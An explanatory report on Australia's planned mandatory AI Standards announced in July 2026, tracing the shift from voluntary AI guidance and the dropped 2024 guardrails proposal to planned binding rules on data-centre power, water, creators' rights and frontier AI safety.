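# Australia's planned Standards for AI and the move from voluntary guidance to law

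## What was announced on 15 July 2026

The Australian Standards for AI are planned mandatory national rules for large data centres, which house the servers that artificial intelligence runs on, and for AI training, the computing-heavy process of building a model from data. Labor Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced them on 15 July 2026 in a speech at the University of Sydney. Despite the name, they would be law, unlike the technical standards published by bodies such as Standards Australia. In November the government added mandatory AI protections and a regulator to enforce them to the plan. The national union federation, the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), applauded this in *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*. No bill had appeared by early December 2026, so all of these measures are still proposals.

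### How Australia makes its laws

Australia is a federation with a federal Parliament, six state and two territory parliaments, and over 500 local councils, according to the Parliamentary Education Office's *Three levels of government*. Section 51 of the Constitution lists the subjects on which the federal Parliament may legislate, and subjects not listed belong to the states. The same office's *How does the constitution divide powers of the Government and how were the State responsibilities derived?* explains that some subjects fall to both, and that a federal law may override a state law if the two conflict. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Three levels of government in Australia* lists electricity as a state responsibility. States and councils also grant many of the planning approvals that a large building needs. A prime minister who wants uniform rules for data centres therefore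 has good reason to seek the states' cooperation.

The forum for that is National Cabinet, where the Prime Minister meets with the six premiers and two chief ministers. It meets at least four times a year and prefers to decide by consensus. It cannot make laws. Each leader has to put a decision to their own parliament, according to the Parliamentary Education Office's *National Cabinet*. The terms of reference leave every government's powers intact, so an agreement there is political, and a state that is slow to act on it has broken no law.

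Government guidance sets out what ministers would like companies to do, but companies can ignore it without breaking the law. The Data Centre Expectations that the federal government issued in March 2026 are guidance. A bill, or draft law, becomes an Act once the House of Representatives and the Senate pass it in identical form and the Governor-General gives Royal Assent, according to the Parliament of Australia's website. An Act can let a minister write detailed rules under it. According to the Parliamentary Education Office's *Delegated law*, these rules have the same force as an Act and take effect on registration, without a vote, but either House can strike them out. A member has 15 sitting days to propose this, and if the House reaches no decision in the next 15, the rules are struck out automatically.

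Albanese gave some reason to expect heavy use of such rules when he said he did not want to legislate for every possible risk and wanted room to deal with issues "in real time". If the bill follows that approach, Parliament may vote on the outline of a duty and leave a minister to set the number that determines how strict it is.

### What Albanese promised

In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) called the planned framework "Clear, consistent and mandatory" and said it would absorb the March expectations. He said he would seek the premiers' agreement in August and aim to bring legislation to Parliament early in 2027. Besides these commitments, he expressed hopes for investment and jobs and gave a long list of work that other ministers already had under way.

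The University of Sydney's *Experts respond to PM's 'AI in Australia's interest' address* (2026) described the task the Prime Minister had set as involving both opportunities and security, environmental and social challenges. The promises look uneven across those areas.

| Consideration | Legal duty promised | Aims and coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | None on jobs or local industry | Attract AI investment; create secure jobs; have more Australian firms and universities develop AI; the Treasurer's work on productivity |
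| Social | Creators keep control of their work, including its price, when companies train AI | Community input on sites; talks on AI in schools and workplaces; a separate "digital duty of care" for online services |
| Security | None | Sovereign capability; work by the defence and home affairs ministers with intelligence partners |
| Environmental | New power supply, grid costs, energy efficiency, water use and water infrastructure | The energy minister's work with the states and market bodies |

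The power duties are the most definite part of the announcement. Operators of the next generation of large data centres would have to underwrite new supply, pay their full share of connecting to the grid, and put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out. The speech and the accompanying media release differ on some points, which the bill will have to settle. The requirement to return as much energy as a centre uses appears only in the speech. Albanese issued the release, *AI in Australia's interests*, with Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy. It instead includes a duty to reduce power use when the grid needs it, which Albanese had not mentioned in his speech at the university. The speech was also firmer on location. Albanese spoke of "clear rules" for where centres go, whereas the release has the federal government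 working with the states to find appropriate sites.

Albanese promised creators a law but left its content open. He said companies should not train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the artist's control, and "Our laws will spell that out, plain as day." Rita Matulionyte, a law academic at Macquarie University, welcomed the principle but pointed out in *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?* (2026) that he did not make clear what those laws might look like.

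The government offered workers less than it offered creators. In a *Television interview* that evening with the ABC, the public broadcaster, Sarah Ferguson asked Albanese whether he backed the unions' call for enforceable agreements that would make businesses consult staff before introducing AI. He pointed to existing workplace bargaining and said that successful businesses bring their workforce with them, which encourages employers to consult but would not bind them. The economic promises are also not binding. Albanese said Australia could not settle for "a short-term boom in capital expenditure and construction", but he named no duty to hire, train or buy locally.

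The gap between the language and the commitments seems widest on security. Albanese spoke repeatedly of sovereignty and warned against handing control to foreign monopolies. Ferguson told him that Canada was spending $2 billion on its own computing capacity and that Britain was doing the same, and asked why Australia was not. Albanese answered that the money would come overwhelmingly from private companies and that Australian rules would provide the sovereignty. However, rules on power and water give a government no control over the models themselves. In *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, the political journalist Karen Middleton (2026) describes how, in June, President Trump restricted global access to Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic that could reportedly hack some of the world's most secure systems. Australia was not on the list of permitted countries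 until he eased the ban, although it belongs to Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group that includes the United States. Hosting data centres might give Australia something to bargain with next time, but nothing in the July plan would guarantee access.

Albanese also said Australia would be the first country to bring "these issues" into a single national framework. Matulionyte judged this overstated because the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and has its own AI Office. Her objection holds if the claim was about AI in general. But in the speech, Albanese made the claim straight after discussing location, energy and water, and the release limits it to large data centres and AI training. The EU's law is not an obvious counterexample to that much more modest claim.

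### The Office of AI

Part of the announcement took effect the same day, when Albanese set up an Office of AI in his own department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. He compared it with the coordinated approaches earlier governments took to civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s. He said the government had until then handled AI issue by issue and sector by sector.

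The office designs rules but does not enforce them. According to *Office of AI*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, its job is to coordinate across agencies to design and legislate the standards and to "unlock AI training in Australia". The same small body will therefore write conditions for an industry and help attract it. These jobs need not conflict, but a company that finds a condition too costly will have an obvious place to argue against it. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (2026) noted that the move could signal coordination or, more cynically, "a single door for lobbyists to come knocking".

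Albanese told the ABC that final decisions stay with Cabinet. When Ferguson asked who would ensure a data centre kept to its energy and water limits, he said those limits would be a condition of approval, and that many approvals come through state and local government. So in July the plan had an office to draft the rules but no dedicated body to enforce them. Opposition Leader Angus Taylor mocked Albanese's arrangement as "an office inside his own office", according to Rintoul in *Anthony Albanese's artificial intelligence pivot to aggressive government regulation opens way for AI fight*.

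### Why the government thinks it can set terms

Albanese argued that Australia, a middle-sized country that builds few advanced models, can still set terms for the companies that do, because AI cannot expand without a physical footprint and "needs our land and energy and computing power to operate". Companies want to build in Australia because it has space, sunlight, political stability and close ties with Asia's growing economies, and the government can attach conditions when it gives them permission. Those conditions have to be set before construction, he argued, because "We cannot revisit this issue after companies have built whatever they want".

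The argument also depends on the states acting together. Albanese told the ABC that companies would otherwise play one state off against another for bigger incentives, as promoters of sporting events do. This is the main reason he gave for taking the plan to National Cabinet.

The leverage the government gains from controlling sites depends on how much the companies want Australian sites in particular. De Silva, Shteyman and Ikonomou reported for the news agency AAP, in *New rules for AI as critics lash 'energy vampires'*, that Anthropic had lobbied for clarity on copyright in connection with a $21.6 billion investment. After the speech, a company spokesman said that Anthropic respected the process and took its responsibility to meet the government's terms seriously. That is mild support for Albanese's view, though the company risked nothing by saying so before a draft law existed. Control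 over sites also applies to companies that build or train in Australia, but does not obviously extend to those that serve Australian users from servers abroad.

The timetable is also hard to reconcile with the argument that the government must set terms before companies build. On that argument, each approval granted before the law begins weakens the government's bargaining position. Greenpeace made this point on the day, calling for a moratorium on approvals until binding energy and water rules were in place and accusing Albanese of "rolling out the red carpet" with no plan to regulate before 2027. Only hours earlier, New York had imposed a one-year halt on new data centres. Albanese declined to pause AI, saying a pause would cut Australia off from the benefits and leave it open to risks created elsewhere. That is a reasonable argument against stopping AI development, but it does not really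 address a call to delay particular data centres for some months.

### Why July

Albanese had to manage party politics as well as policy. The Labor Party's national conference, held once each parliamentary term, was to open in Adelaide on 23 July, and the unions affiliated with the party wanted commitments on AI. De Silva's *Labor national conference will discuss AI at annual three-day event in Adelaide* reports a long list of demands. The transport union sought human oversight of safety-critical work, with retraining and income protection for drivers who lose their jobs to automation. The media union wanted a guaranteed share of revenue for creators. Government sources told de Silva they hoped the Prime Minister's intervention would ease some of this pressure. BowerGroupAsia, a consultancy, told its clients in *Australian Prime Minister Albanese Seeks To Legislate AI Standards* that he wanted,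 in part, to control the agenda.

People outside the party were anxious too. Middleton cites a global survey by Melbourne University and KPMG that found Australians among the least trusting of AI, and an August poll in which only 23 per cent would be happy to have a data centre nearby. Ministers had also watched Americans protest against rising power bills near new centres. Some of the distrust concerned AI at work. A shop workers' union described a supermarket employee of thirty years' experience who received a written warning, and later a final one, because of alerts from an AI system that monitored checkout scanning. Nobody told the employee what error rate was acceptable or how the alerts were verified. The rules Albanese outlined in July would not have addressed that case.

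Unions welcomed the announcement. In the ACTU's *Unions welcome PM's AI intervention* (2026), its secretary, Sally McManus, called the move towards mandatory data centre rules "a win for workers". On its first day, the ALP National Conference voted unanimously for a national taskforce to give workers and unions a role in AI policy. In *ALP National Conference endorses Fair AI Taskforce*, the law firm Gadens distinguishes the taskforce from the AI Standards, noting that the taskforce is a commitment in the party's platform and has no legal force.

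Albanese explained the early move by pointing to Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, which he had announced in September 2024. He said critics had called the ban too late and too hard, but more than 20 countries had since adopted or begun adopting their own age restrictions. "Imagine if the world had acted a decade ago," he said. The precedent supports part of his case, because it suggests that a country of Australia's size can act first and have others follow. Middleton reports that it also emboldened him to stand up to the technology companies. The number of imitators shows that the ban was popular with other governments, but it is weak evidence that the ban worked. The two policies also differ in scope, as the ban applies to services Australians use, wherever the company is based, while the July plan dealt mainly with what companies build and train in Australia.

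The sharpest criticism from inside Labor came the day before the speech, from Ed Husic, the former industry minister who had proposed mandatory guardrails for AI before losing his post in 2025. According to FBC News' *'Getting this right'* (2026), he told Sky News that giving big technology companies social licence, roughly public acceptance of what they do, was a path "sadly doomed to failure". He said that decades of self-regulation had not worked and that no company would adopt guardrails alone while its rivals went without. Husic was not referring to the AI Standards, though a reader could easily think so from the headline of SBS News' less detailed report, *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call from inside Labor* (2026).

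The next evening, Ferguson asked Albanese about Husic's dismissal of social licence. Albanese replied that companies do want social licence, that the government was already going to regulate, and that Husic would not have known because the decision had come through Cabinet that week. Husic softened on 16 July, calling the plan "the start of a shift" and saying he expected more detail, as Rintoul reported. Albanese had the stronger case on whether there would be binding rules at all. But Husic was concerned about guardrails that limit the risks of AI itself, and the binding duties announced on 15 July covered electricity, water and copyright.

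## The voluntary guidance that came before, and what changes

In September 2024, when Husic was industry minister, his department proposed the guardrails he wanted as a law on risky uses of AI in any industry. The government dropped that proposal in December 2025. The other main federal documents on AI from 2019 to March 2026 contained only advice or government expectations, which companies could ignore without penalty. The AI Standards would be binding, so they clearly differ from those documents. It is less clear that they would revive the 2024 proposal, because they would apply mostly to different companies.

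### Ethics principles and a voluntary standard

The AI Ethics Principles of 2019 are eight values for organisations that design or use AI, including fairness, privacy protection and accountability. An organisation that disregarded them faced no legal consequences unless it also broke a law. In 2023 the government asked the public how it should regulate AI. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the overwhelming view in the submissions was that voluntary compliance with the principles was no longer enough where the risks were high. In January 2024 the government reported a broad consensus that voluntary commitments from companies could not prevent harm.

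It nevertheless began with another voluntary document, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), published on 5 September 2024. The standard consists of ten "guardrails", or practices meant to keep AI systems from doing harm. The department asked organisations to make someone responsible for their AI, assess the risks of each use, protect their data and systems, test each system before release and monitor it afterwards, and keep a human able to step in. It also asked them to tell people when they were dealing with AI, give those affected a way to challenge decisions, share information with other firms in the supply chain, keep records that an outsider could check, and consult the people their systems affect.

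The standard covered every organisation in the supply chain, but the department wrote the first version mainly for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system to provide a product or service. A bank that buys a tool to assess loans is a deployer, and the company that built the tool is a developer. Most Australian businesses involved with AI are deployers, and they had told the department that they needed the most help.

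Husic supported this with figures from the Responsible AI Index 2024, as quoted in the law firm Clayton Utz's *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms*. The survey found that 78 per cent of Australian businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but they were right in only 29 per cent of cases. On average, organisations had adopted 12 of 38 responsible practices. These figures suggest that many businesses would benefit from the clear instructions the department was now giving them. They also suggest that businesses are poor judges of their own conduct, which no one else would assess under a voluntary standard.

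The voluntary standard creates no new legal duties, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources acknowledges in *The 10 guardrails*, although much of it reads like law and often uses the word "must". It could still have some indirect force. The department advised deployers to write the guardrails into their contracts with suppliers, and a supplier that signed such a contract would owe those duties to its customer. The department also told businesses that the standard was a guide to what future legislation might look like. It overstated the standard's value when it assured businesses on its web page that complying with the standard would also mean complying with international laws. No general checklist could guarantee that, and this one left out the formal assessments that the European Union requires for high-risk systems.

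### The 2024 proposal for binding rules

On the same day, the department opened a consultation on making guardrails compulsory. Its proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, described the existing regulatory system as "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Many Australian laws put duties on the business that uses a system, although the company that built it may be the only one able to fix a fault. These laws also tend to apply after harm occurs, when a victim sues or a regulator investigates, and a case is hard to prove when nobody can explain how a system reached its decision. The department wanted duties that apply before a product reaches the market, as they already do for medicines.

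Under the proposal, a system could count as high-risk because of how people would use it. An organisation would have to consider possible harm to:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, or something of similar significance
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law

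It would then weigh how severe and widespread any of these harms would be. In the department's examples, software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it affects people's access to work and may discriminate, while software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records would probably not be. Unlocking a personal phone with facial recognition would not necessarily be high-risk either, though other uses of the same technology might be.

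The EU and Canada had instead listed the uses they considered high-risk. The department's approach was more flexible, since a list can catch harmless uses and miss new ones. The drawback is that each company makes the first judgement about whether the law applies to it, and the Responsible AI Index gives little reason to trust that judgement. The department recognised that companies might want more certainty and asked whether it should add a list.

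General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, needed a different approach because nobody can foresee all their uses. The department proposed applying the guardrails to all of them, but also asked whether a narrower rule would be better, such as one covering only models trained with more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ computing operations. It noted that companies abroad build most of the highly capable models, and wanted Australia's rules to resemble other countries' so that developers would not face a separate set of demands.

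Nine of the ten mandatory guardrails closely matched the voluntary ones. The tenth would have required a conformity assessment, a formal check that a system meets the rules, where the voluntary standard asked organisations to consult the people affected. Organisations would have had to complete the assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market, and repeat it periodically and after any significant change. The department left open who would carry out the assessments, and the guardrail would have been much weaker than it sounds if developers could assess themselves.

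Some of the other duties also went beyond good internal management. Organisations would have had to give authorities their records on request. Deployers would have had to report serious failures to the developer so that the developer could fix the model. Anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have had to disclose the training run to the government.

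The department offered three ways to turn the guardrails into law, which differed mainly in who would enforce them. Parliament could amend existing Acts one sector at a time, and each regulator would enforce the guardrails in its own field. It could pass a framework law with one set of definitions and guardrails and leave enforcement to the existing regulators. Or it could pass a single AI Act with its own monitoring and enforcement arrangements. Amending Acts one by one would be the least disruptive, but the department had already warned that working sector by sector was producing gaps and inconsistent protection.

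The consultation lasted a month. It closed on 4 October 2024, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility*, by the lawyers Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024). No bill followed, so the proposal never placed a duty on anyone.

### Why the government retreated in 2025

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended against mandatory guardrails in an interim report. According to the law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026), the Commission preferred to rely on existing technology-neutral laws to avoid discouraging innovation. A technology-neutral law prohibits an outcome, such as misleading a customer, whatever tool the business used.

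The Commission's Stephen King (2026) makes this argument more fully in *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions*. Bad actors can use AI anywhere, he says, so every regulator and every law has to be ready for it. He supports "review and adapt", in which the government checks each law for gaps and fills them. He considers it naïve to expect one AI law to deal with every harm and benefit, and warns that the complexity such a law would create could hold back adoption.

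This argument is persuasive where a good law already exists. A lender that rejects applicants because of their race breaks discrimination law whether a person or a model makes the decision, and a second law saying so would add little beyond paperwork. The argument is weaker for the gaps the department identified in 2024. A regulator of banks or hospitals can prepare thoroughly for AI and still have no authority over how a company trains a model.

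In the *HTI submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025), researchers at the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute shared the Commission's preference for technology-neutral laws and agreed that the government should look for gaps in the areas of greatest risk. But they thought high-risk AI also needed framework legislation, with default rules that other Acts could replace where those Acts were already adequate. Such replaceable rules seem a fairly good answer to the worry about duplication.

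The Institute argued that the government should model the harms of AI as rigorously as the benefits. It cited online scams, which cost Australians $2 billion in 2024 and which AI is making more common. It also cited Robodebt, an automated government scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients and whose failures had cost taxpayers more than $2.4 billion to repair. Neither figure measures the cost of AI, because people ran online scams long before generative AI and Robodebt relied on a crude calculation. Robodebt was also already unlawful, so the problem was not simply a missing law. But the existing laws took years to stop it, which supports the department's earlier point about preventing harm instead of repairing it.

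The Institute also disputed the assumption that regulation reduces productivity. It argued that clear rules give businesses certainty and make customers more willing to trust AI products. This is plausible if the rules are clear, but the 2024 definition of high-risk AI would have left many businesses unsure whether it applied to them.

By October 2025 the government seemed to be moving towards the Commission's position. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), published on 21 October, replaced the ten voluntary guardrails with six practices. The Centre, a government body that helps industry adopt AI, asked organisations to:

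- decide who is accountable
- understand impacts and plan accordingly
- measure and manage risks
- share essential information
- test and monitor
- maintain human control

The National AI Centre said it had condensed the 2024 standard and removed redundant language. It also widened the audience to include developers, and issued a short version for organisations new to AI and a detailed one for specialists. The detailed version includes all the practices in the 2024 standard.

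The new guidance dropped the prospect of a law as a reason for businesses to adopt it. In 2024 the department had told businesses to follow the standard partly because legislation might resemble it. The Centre's four reasons for adopting the new guidance included customer trust and alignment with international standards, but not preparing for an Australian law. White & Case's *Australia launches new AI guidance* called it "somewhat surprising" that the government had replaced the standard after only 12 months, and questioned what would become of the mandatory guardrails.

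### The AI Safety Institute and the National AI Plan

In November the government announced a new institute to study the risks of AI. Ayres and Charlton (2025), in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, said it would evaluate new AI capabilities, share information across government and advise where laws might need updating. They also promised it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The ministers announced no power to fine a company or demand access to its models, although that wording suggests a regulator. In December the government described a more modest role for the institute, supporting existing regulators to secure compliance.

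The Institute examines how companies build and train models, and what those models can do, because a dangerous capability can cause harm in many places at once. It also tracks harm to people who encounter AI in use, and passes what it learns to ministers and regulators. Charlton declared it operational in the 2026 *Speech to AFR AI Summit*. According to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026), by 21 July the Institute had begun safety testing of frontier AI systems and had finished a project with the Gradient Institute on the risks of interactions between several AI agents. The government now has expertise that it lacked in 2024, but the Institute does not give it a way to stop a company from releasing a model that fails a test.

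The retreat became official in December 2025 with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025). The plan's three goals are to capture the economic opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. Under the third, the government said that "established laws remain the foundation" for addressing AI risks. Regulators would stay responsible for AI within their own fields, and ministers would bring in targeted laws where they found a need. Most of the plan sets tasks for the government itself. It asked businesses to adopt AI responsibly and referred them to the October guidance for instructions.

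The government gave practical reasons for this. Existing laws are flexible and mostly technology-neutral, and regulators already know their industries. Businesses often say they are unsure about their liability when they adopt AI, and the government thought it could help by clarifying how current laws apply. It also considered investment. Between 2023 and 2025, companies announced plans for Australian data centres that could grow to more than $100 billion.

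Fifteen months earlier, the same department had judged the regulatory system unfit for the job. The plan contains little evidence that the gaps had closed. Many of the actions it lists against AI harms are reviews, consultations or reforms still under way, including an overhaul of privacy law. The change of position seems to come more from a different view of the costs of regulation than from any improvement in how well the old laws worked.

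Law academics Goldenfein, Weatherall and Parker made a similar criticism in *Australia full speed ahead on AI train*, soon after the plan appeared. They accept that avoiding big legal changes makes sense if the main aim is to attract data centres, but object that more than 75 per cent of Australians want AI regulation and that the EU, South Korea, Japan, Brazil and China all have rules for AI-specific risks. These facts show demand for rules and that other governments consider them workable, but they don't show that the 2024 guardrails were the right ones.

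The academics' more telling point is that the government's reliance on existing laws requires keeping those laws up to date. They list a backlog of reforms that includes privacy, consumer protection, copyright, the government's own automated decisions and a digital duty of care. They say the claim that the legal framework is strong would be "much more credible" with a plan for clearing this backlog. King and the Commission ought to agree, since "review and adapt" only works if the laws are updated.

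### From data centre expectations to binding rules

The plan also contained the beginnings of what became the AI Standards. In it, the government said it was working with the states on national principles for data centres. In March 2026 it issued the Data Centre Expectations, in which it asked developers of data centres and AI infrastructure to meet conditions on power, water and community consultation. Charlton described the Expectations as regulation and as "rules", but a developer that fell short broke no law, though it risked losing goodwill. It might also have waited longer to build, because the government had said in the December plan that it was exploring ways to coordinate approvals with the states for projects that aligned with its principles.

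Charlton's speech also explained why a government keen on investment would make demands of investors. He argued that the industry needs trust to grow, and that Australians have little of it. In the Melbourne University and KPMG survey, only 30 per cent of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share in any of the 47 countries. He warned that in the United States, community opposition had blocked an estimated $18 billion of data centre projects and delayed another $46 billion. People had told him the expectations would scare off investment, and he replied that they were "what makes the investment durable".

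This helps explain the government's path. In 2025, concern for investment was a reason to avoid binding guardrails. By 2026 it had become a reason to set firm conditions on data centres, because angry neighbours and rising power bills now threatened the investment itself. This reasoning is strongest for harms that people can see and blame on a particular building. It gives much less reason to regulate a hiring algorithm, which may treat thousands of applicants unfairly without any of them knowing.

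The Expectations became a plan for law in July, when Albanese promised to absorb them into the AI Standards. The AI Standards therefore grew mainly out of the government's data centre policy. The 2024 guardrails had little influence on them until November, when the government added safety duties for frontier AI companies.

### How the 2024 and 2026 plans compare

White & Case said the July announcement "reverses" the earlier reliance on voluntary instruments and existing law. Comparing the two plans shows how far that is true.

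| | Mandatory guardrails proposal, 2024 | AI Standards, as planned in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding if Parliament had passed a law; dropped after consultation | Binding if Parliament passes a law; bill planned for early 2027 |
| Target | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI in any industry; developers of general-purpose models | Large data centres; companies that train AI in Australia; frontier AI companies |
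| Trigger | A risky use, or a model with many possible uses | The size of a data centre; training a model in Australia; developing the most advanced models |
| Main subjects | Testing, human oversight, transparency, complaints, proof of compliance | Power and water; creators' control of their work; safety duties for frontier companies |
| Enforcer | Existing regulators, or new arrangements under an AI Act | Conditions of approval for data centres; a new AI safety regulator for the safety duties |

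White & Case has a good argument about legal force. In December 2025 the government was content to rely on existing laws and voluntary practices, and by July 2026 it wanted a new law that explicitly refers to AI. But the bill has yet to appear, so the plan is only somewhat further along than the 2024 proposal was. That proposal also had a minister's support and a detailed public paper, but it never became law.

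The targets are much less alike. Under the 2024 proposal, a company that uses AI to screen job applicants would have had to make sure the system had been tested, tell applicants about it, and give them a way to complain. As announced, the AI Standards would impose no duties on that company. The 2026 plan focuses mainly on operators of large data centres, who would have had no duty under the 2024 proposal to supply power or save water.

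In 2024 the department said that a system that evaluates workers, and so helps decide what happens to their jobs, might be high-risk. That could include the AI system that monitored checkout scanning and led to warnings for the supermarket employee. If it did, the employer would have needed a process for the employee to contest the result, with a person responsible for reviewing it. The union said something close to this was missing, and the 2026 plan does not include it.

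Both plans deal with AI training, but for different reasons. In 2024 the department wanted to know about large training runs because the computing power used to train a model can indicate how dangerous it may be. In July 2026 Albanese was concerned with whose books, music and art went into a model, which is a separate issue because a company could satisfy artists and still train a dangerous model.

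The two plans are most alike in how they treat advanced models. The 2024 proposal would have covered all general-purpose models because, by the time anyone could foresee a particular harm, it might be too late to prevent it. The November additions apply similar reasoning only to companies that develop the most advanced models, and they include a dedicated regulator. This part of the plan looks like a return to an approach the government had abandoned, but how complete a return depends on the definition of a frontier AI company, which the government has not settled.

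King's reaction to the July announcement suggests that the government had not truly gone back to its 2024 position. Such a return should have dismayed the Productivity Commission, but King called the speech a landmark and supported national rules for data centres, provided they were "targeted and proportionate". He saw no conflict with "review and adapt", because he treats data centres, training and the use of AI as separate problems. King had an interest in finding that the Commission's advice had survived, and he was writing before the November additions. Still, the government's actions support his reading. On 21 July, GovTech Review reported a list of safety priorities that included a digital duty of care, privacy reform, changes to consumer law and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. Three ministers share this work, which would proceed outside the AI Standards, much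 as the December plan envisaged.

The government has reversed its view that AI needs no major law of its own, but it has kept the approach it chose in 2025 for the everyday use of AI. There are still no binding rules for risky uses across the economy, which Husic had wanted.

### What ordinary businesses should follow now

The voluntary guidance remains in place for businesses that only use AI, although the documents have changed names often enough to cause confusion. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has marked the 2024 standard as no longer in use. The National AI Centre's *Essential AI practices* replaced it, and the government presents them as its guidance for responsible AI use. The practices are available on AI.gov.au, which the government launched in May 2026 as a "front door for AI", according to Lab Online's *AI.gov.au launches to help safe and responsible AI use*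 (2026). They still align with the Ethics Principles of 2019, the oldest document in the series, which has outlasted the more detailed 2024 standard.

The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* has two versions. The foundations version is for teams that are starting out or using AI in low-risk ways, and the implementation version is for those with high-risk uses. A lender that uses a model to decide on home loans therefore gets longer and more technical advice than a café with a booking chatbot. Both versions are voluntary, but the 2024 proposal would have turned much of the implementation version into law.

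Ignoring the guidance carries no penalty in itself, but it may still have consequences. The Centre notes that ordinary privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and workplace laws apply to AI, and that a business can be liable for negligence if poor risk management amounts to a failure to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. A business that never tested its system or put anyone in charge of it might find it harder to persuade a court that it took such steps, given that the government had published free instructions for years.

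## Power rules for large data centres

The power duties that Albanese outlined in July cover new supply, the energy a centre must return to the grid, firming, connection costs, efficiency and cuts in demand. Firming means storage or controllable generation for times when wind and solar fall short. *Getting it right* (2026), the September consultation paper from the Prime Minister's department (PM&C), justifies the duties on the grounds that large data centres "cannot drive up energy bills for Australian families and businesses".

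Energy ministers are also working on changes to the electricity market rules. The government has so far mostly described what operators must achieve, and the changed rules would determine much of how they do it.

### How the duties hardened

In March 2026 the government asked data centre developers to secure new clean generation or storage to offset their demand, according to Energy Magazine's *How Australia can power its ballooning data centre fleet*. It also asked them to use industry-leading efficiency measures, contribute to grid security and keep their infrastructure costs off other customers. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the proposals closest to these expectations would get priority in federal approvals. Maddocks, another law firm, lists building new renewable generation among the duties Albanese announced in July. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate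 Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) describes most of the duties in the September version individually.

| Duty | Expectations, March | Announcement, July | Consultation, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| New supply | Secure new clean generation or storage | Underwrite new supply, including renewables | Underwrite new renewables |
| Energy balance | Offset demand | Return at least as much energy as the centre takes | Offset all demand; become a net producer over time |
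| Firming | Storage as one way to offset demand | Build firming | Back renewables with batteries, pumped hydro or gas |
| Grid connection | Keep infrastructure costs off other users | Pay the full share | Pay direct connection costs |
| Efficiency | Industry-leading measures | Energy efficiency requirements | No target reported |
| Demand cuts | Contribute to grid security | Reduce power use when the grid needs it | Cut use when the regional grid is under peak strain |

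The duties gained legal weight in July, but not all of them became stricter. The words "over time" would give operators a grace period that Albanese had not mentioned. The department's heading for the energy duties, "Make a positive contribution to Australia's energy transition", is also looser than a promise to build renewables. The International Business Times quotes both the July speech and the consultation, so some of its details may come from the speech rather than the consultation.

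### Which data centres count as large

Mills (2026), in *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW*, reports that the September proposals set requirements by power capacity. Centres below 30 megawatts would be exempt. Those between 30 and 100 megawatts would have to meet baseline energy and water requirements. Centres above 100 megawatts, and operators whose centres total 150 megawatts, would have heavier duties on community engagement and workforce training.

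The 30 megawatt threshold is fairly well supported, because the International Business Times reports it too. The higher figures come only from Mills, but they are plausible. The department's paper has separate headings on communities and on skills, the two subjects Mills puts in the top tier. Thresholds of 30 and 100 megawatts also appear in draft technical standards for the grid, according to *Data centre energy obligation* (2026), the Australian Energy Market Commission's July advice to energy ministers. The commission (AEMC) makes the rules for the National Electricity Market, the grid that covers eastern and southern Australia. Under its draft, network companies could choose which of the special standards to apply to a centre of 30 to 100 megawatts on a local distribution network, while larger centres would have to meet all of them. The AEMC had raised the lower limit from 5 megawatts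 to match the requirements to the risk to the grid.

New South Wales has proposed a lower threshold of 15 megawatts for its network rules, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *NSW data centre guidelines and network connection consultation paper*. A 20 megawatt centre in Sydney would therefore have to meet the state's duties but not the federal ones.

A centre's tier also depends on whether the bill counts connection capacity or average use. Centres connect to the grid on the basis of the most power they might ever need, and the AEMC notes that they actually use much less. A centre that draws 80 megawatts on average could easily have a connection of more than 100. It would be in the top tier only if the bill counts connection capacity.

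### Paying for new supply

A data centre underwrites a wind or solar farm by giving its developer enough assured income to borrow money and build. It usually does this through a power purchase agreement, in which it promises to buy a volume of electricity for many years at a price fixed in advance. A company the size of Microsoft or Google can sign one directly. Smaller operators often buy a renewable product from their electricity retailer, or buy certificates.

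The AEMC recommended enforcing the duty through certificates because they suit operators of every size. Each certificate, a Renewable Electricity Guarantee of Origin (REGO), represents a megawatt-hour of renewable energy and records which generator produced it and when. Every year the owner of a new data centre would hand over enough certificates to cover the power the centre had used, and only certificates from new generators would count. On-site generation or storage would reduce the number needed. An owner that fell short might pay a penalty of, say, double the market price for each missing certificate. The owner would be liable even if it only rented space to the companies that run the servers, and would have to recover the cost from them by contract.

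The AEMC did not specify how much of its own demand a data centre would have to cover, but gave 70 per cent as an example of a simple rule. That would fall well short of Albanese's promise, since a centre that returns 70 per cent of the energy it takes is still a net user. The AEMC was responding to a request energy ministers made in May, before Albanese's speech, and the two plans will need to use the same figure.

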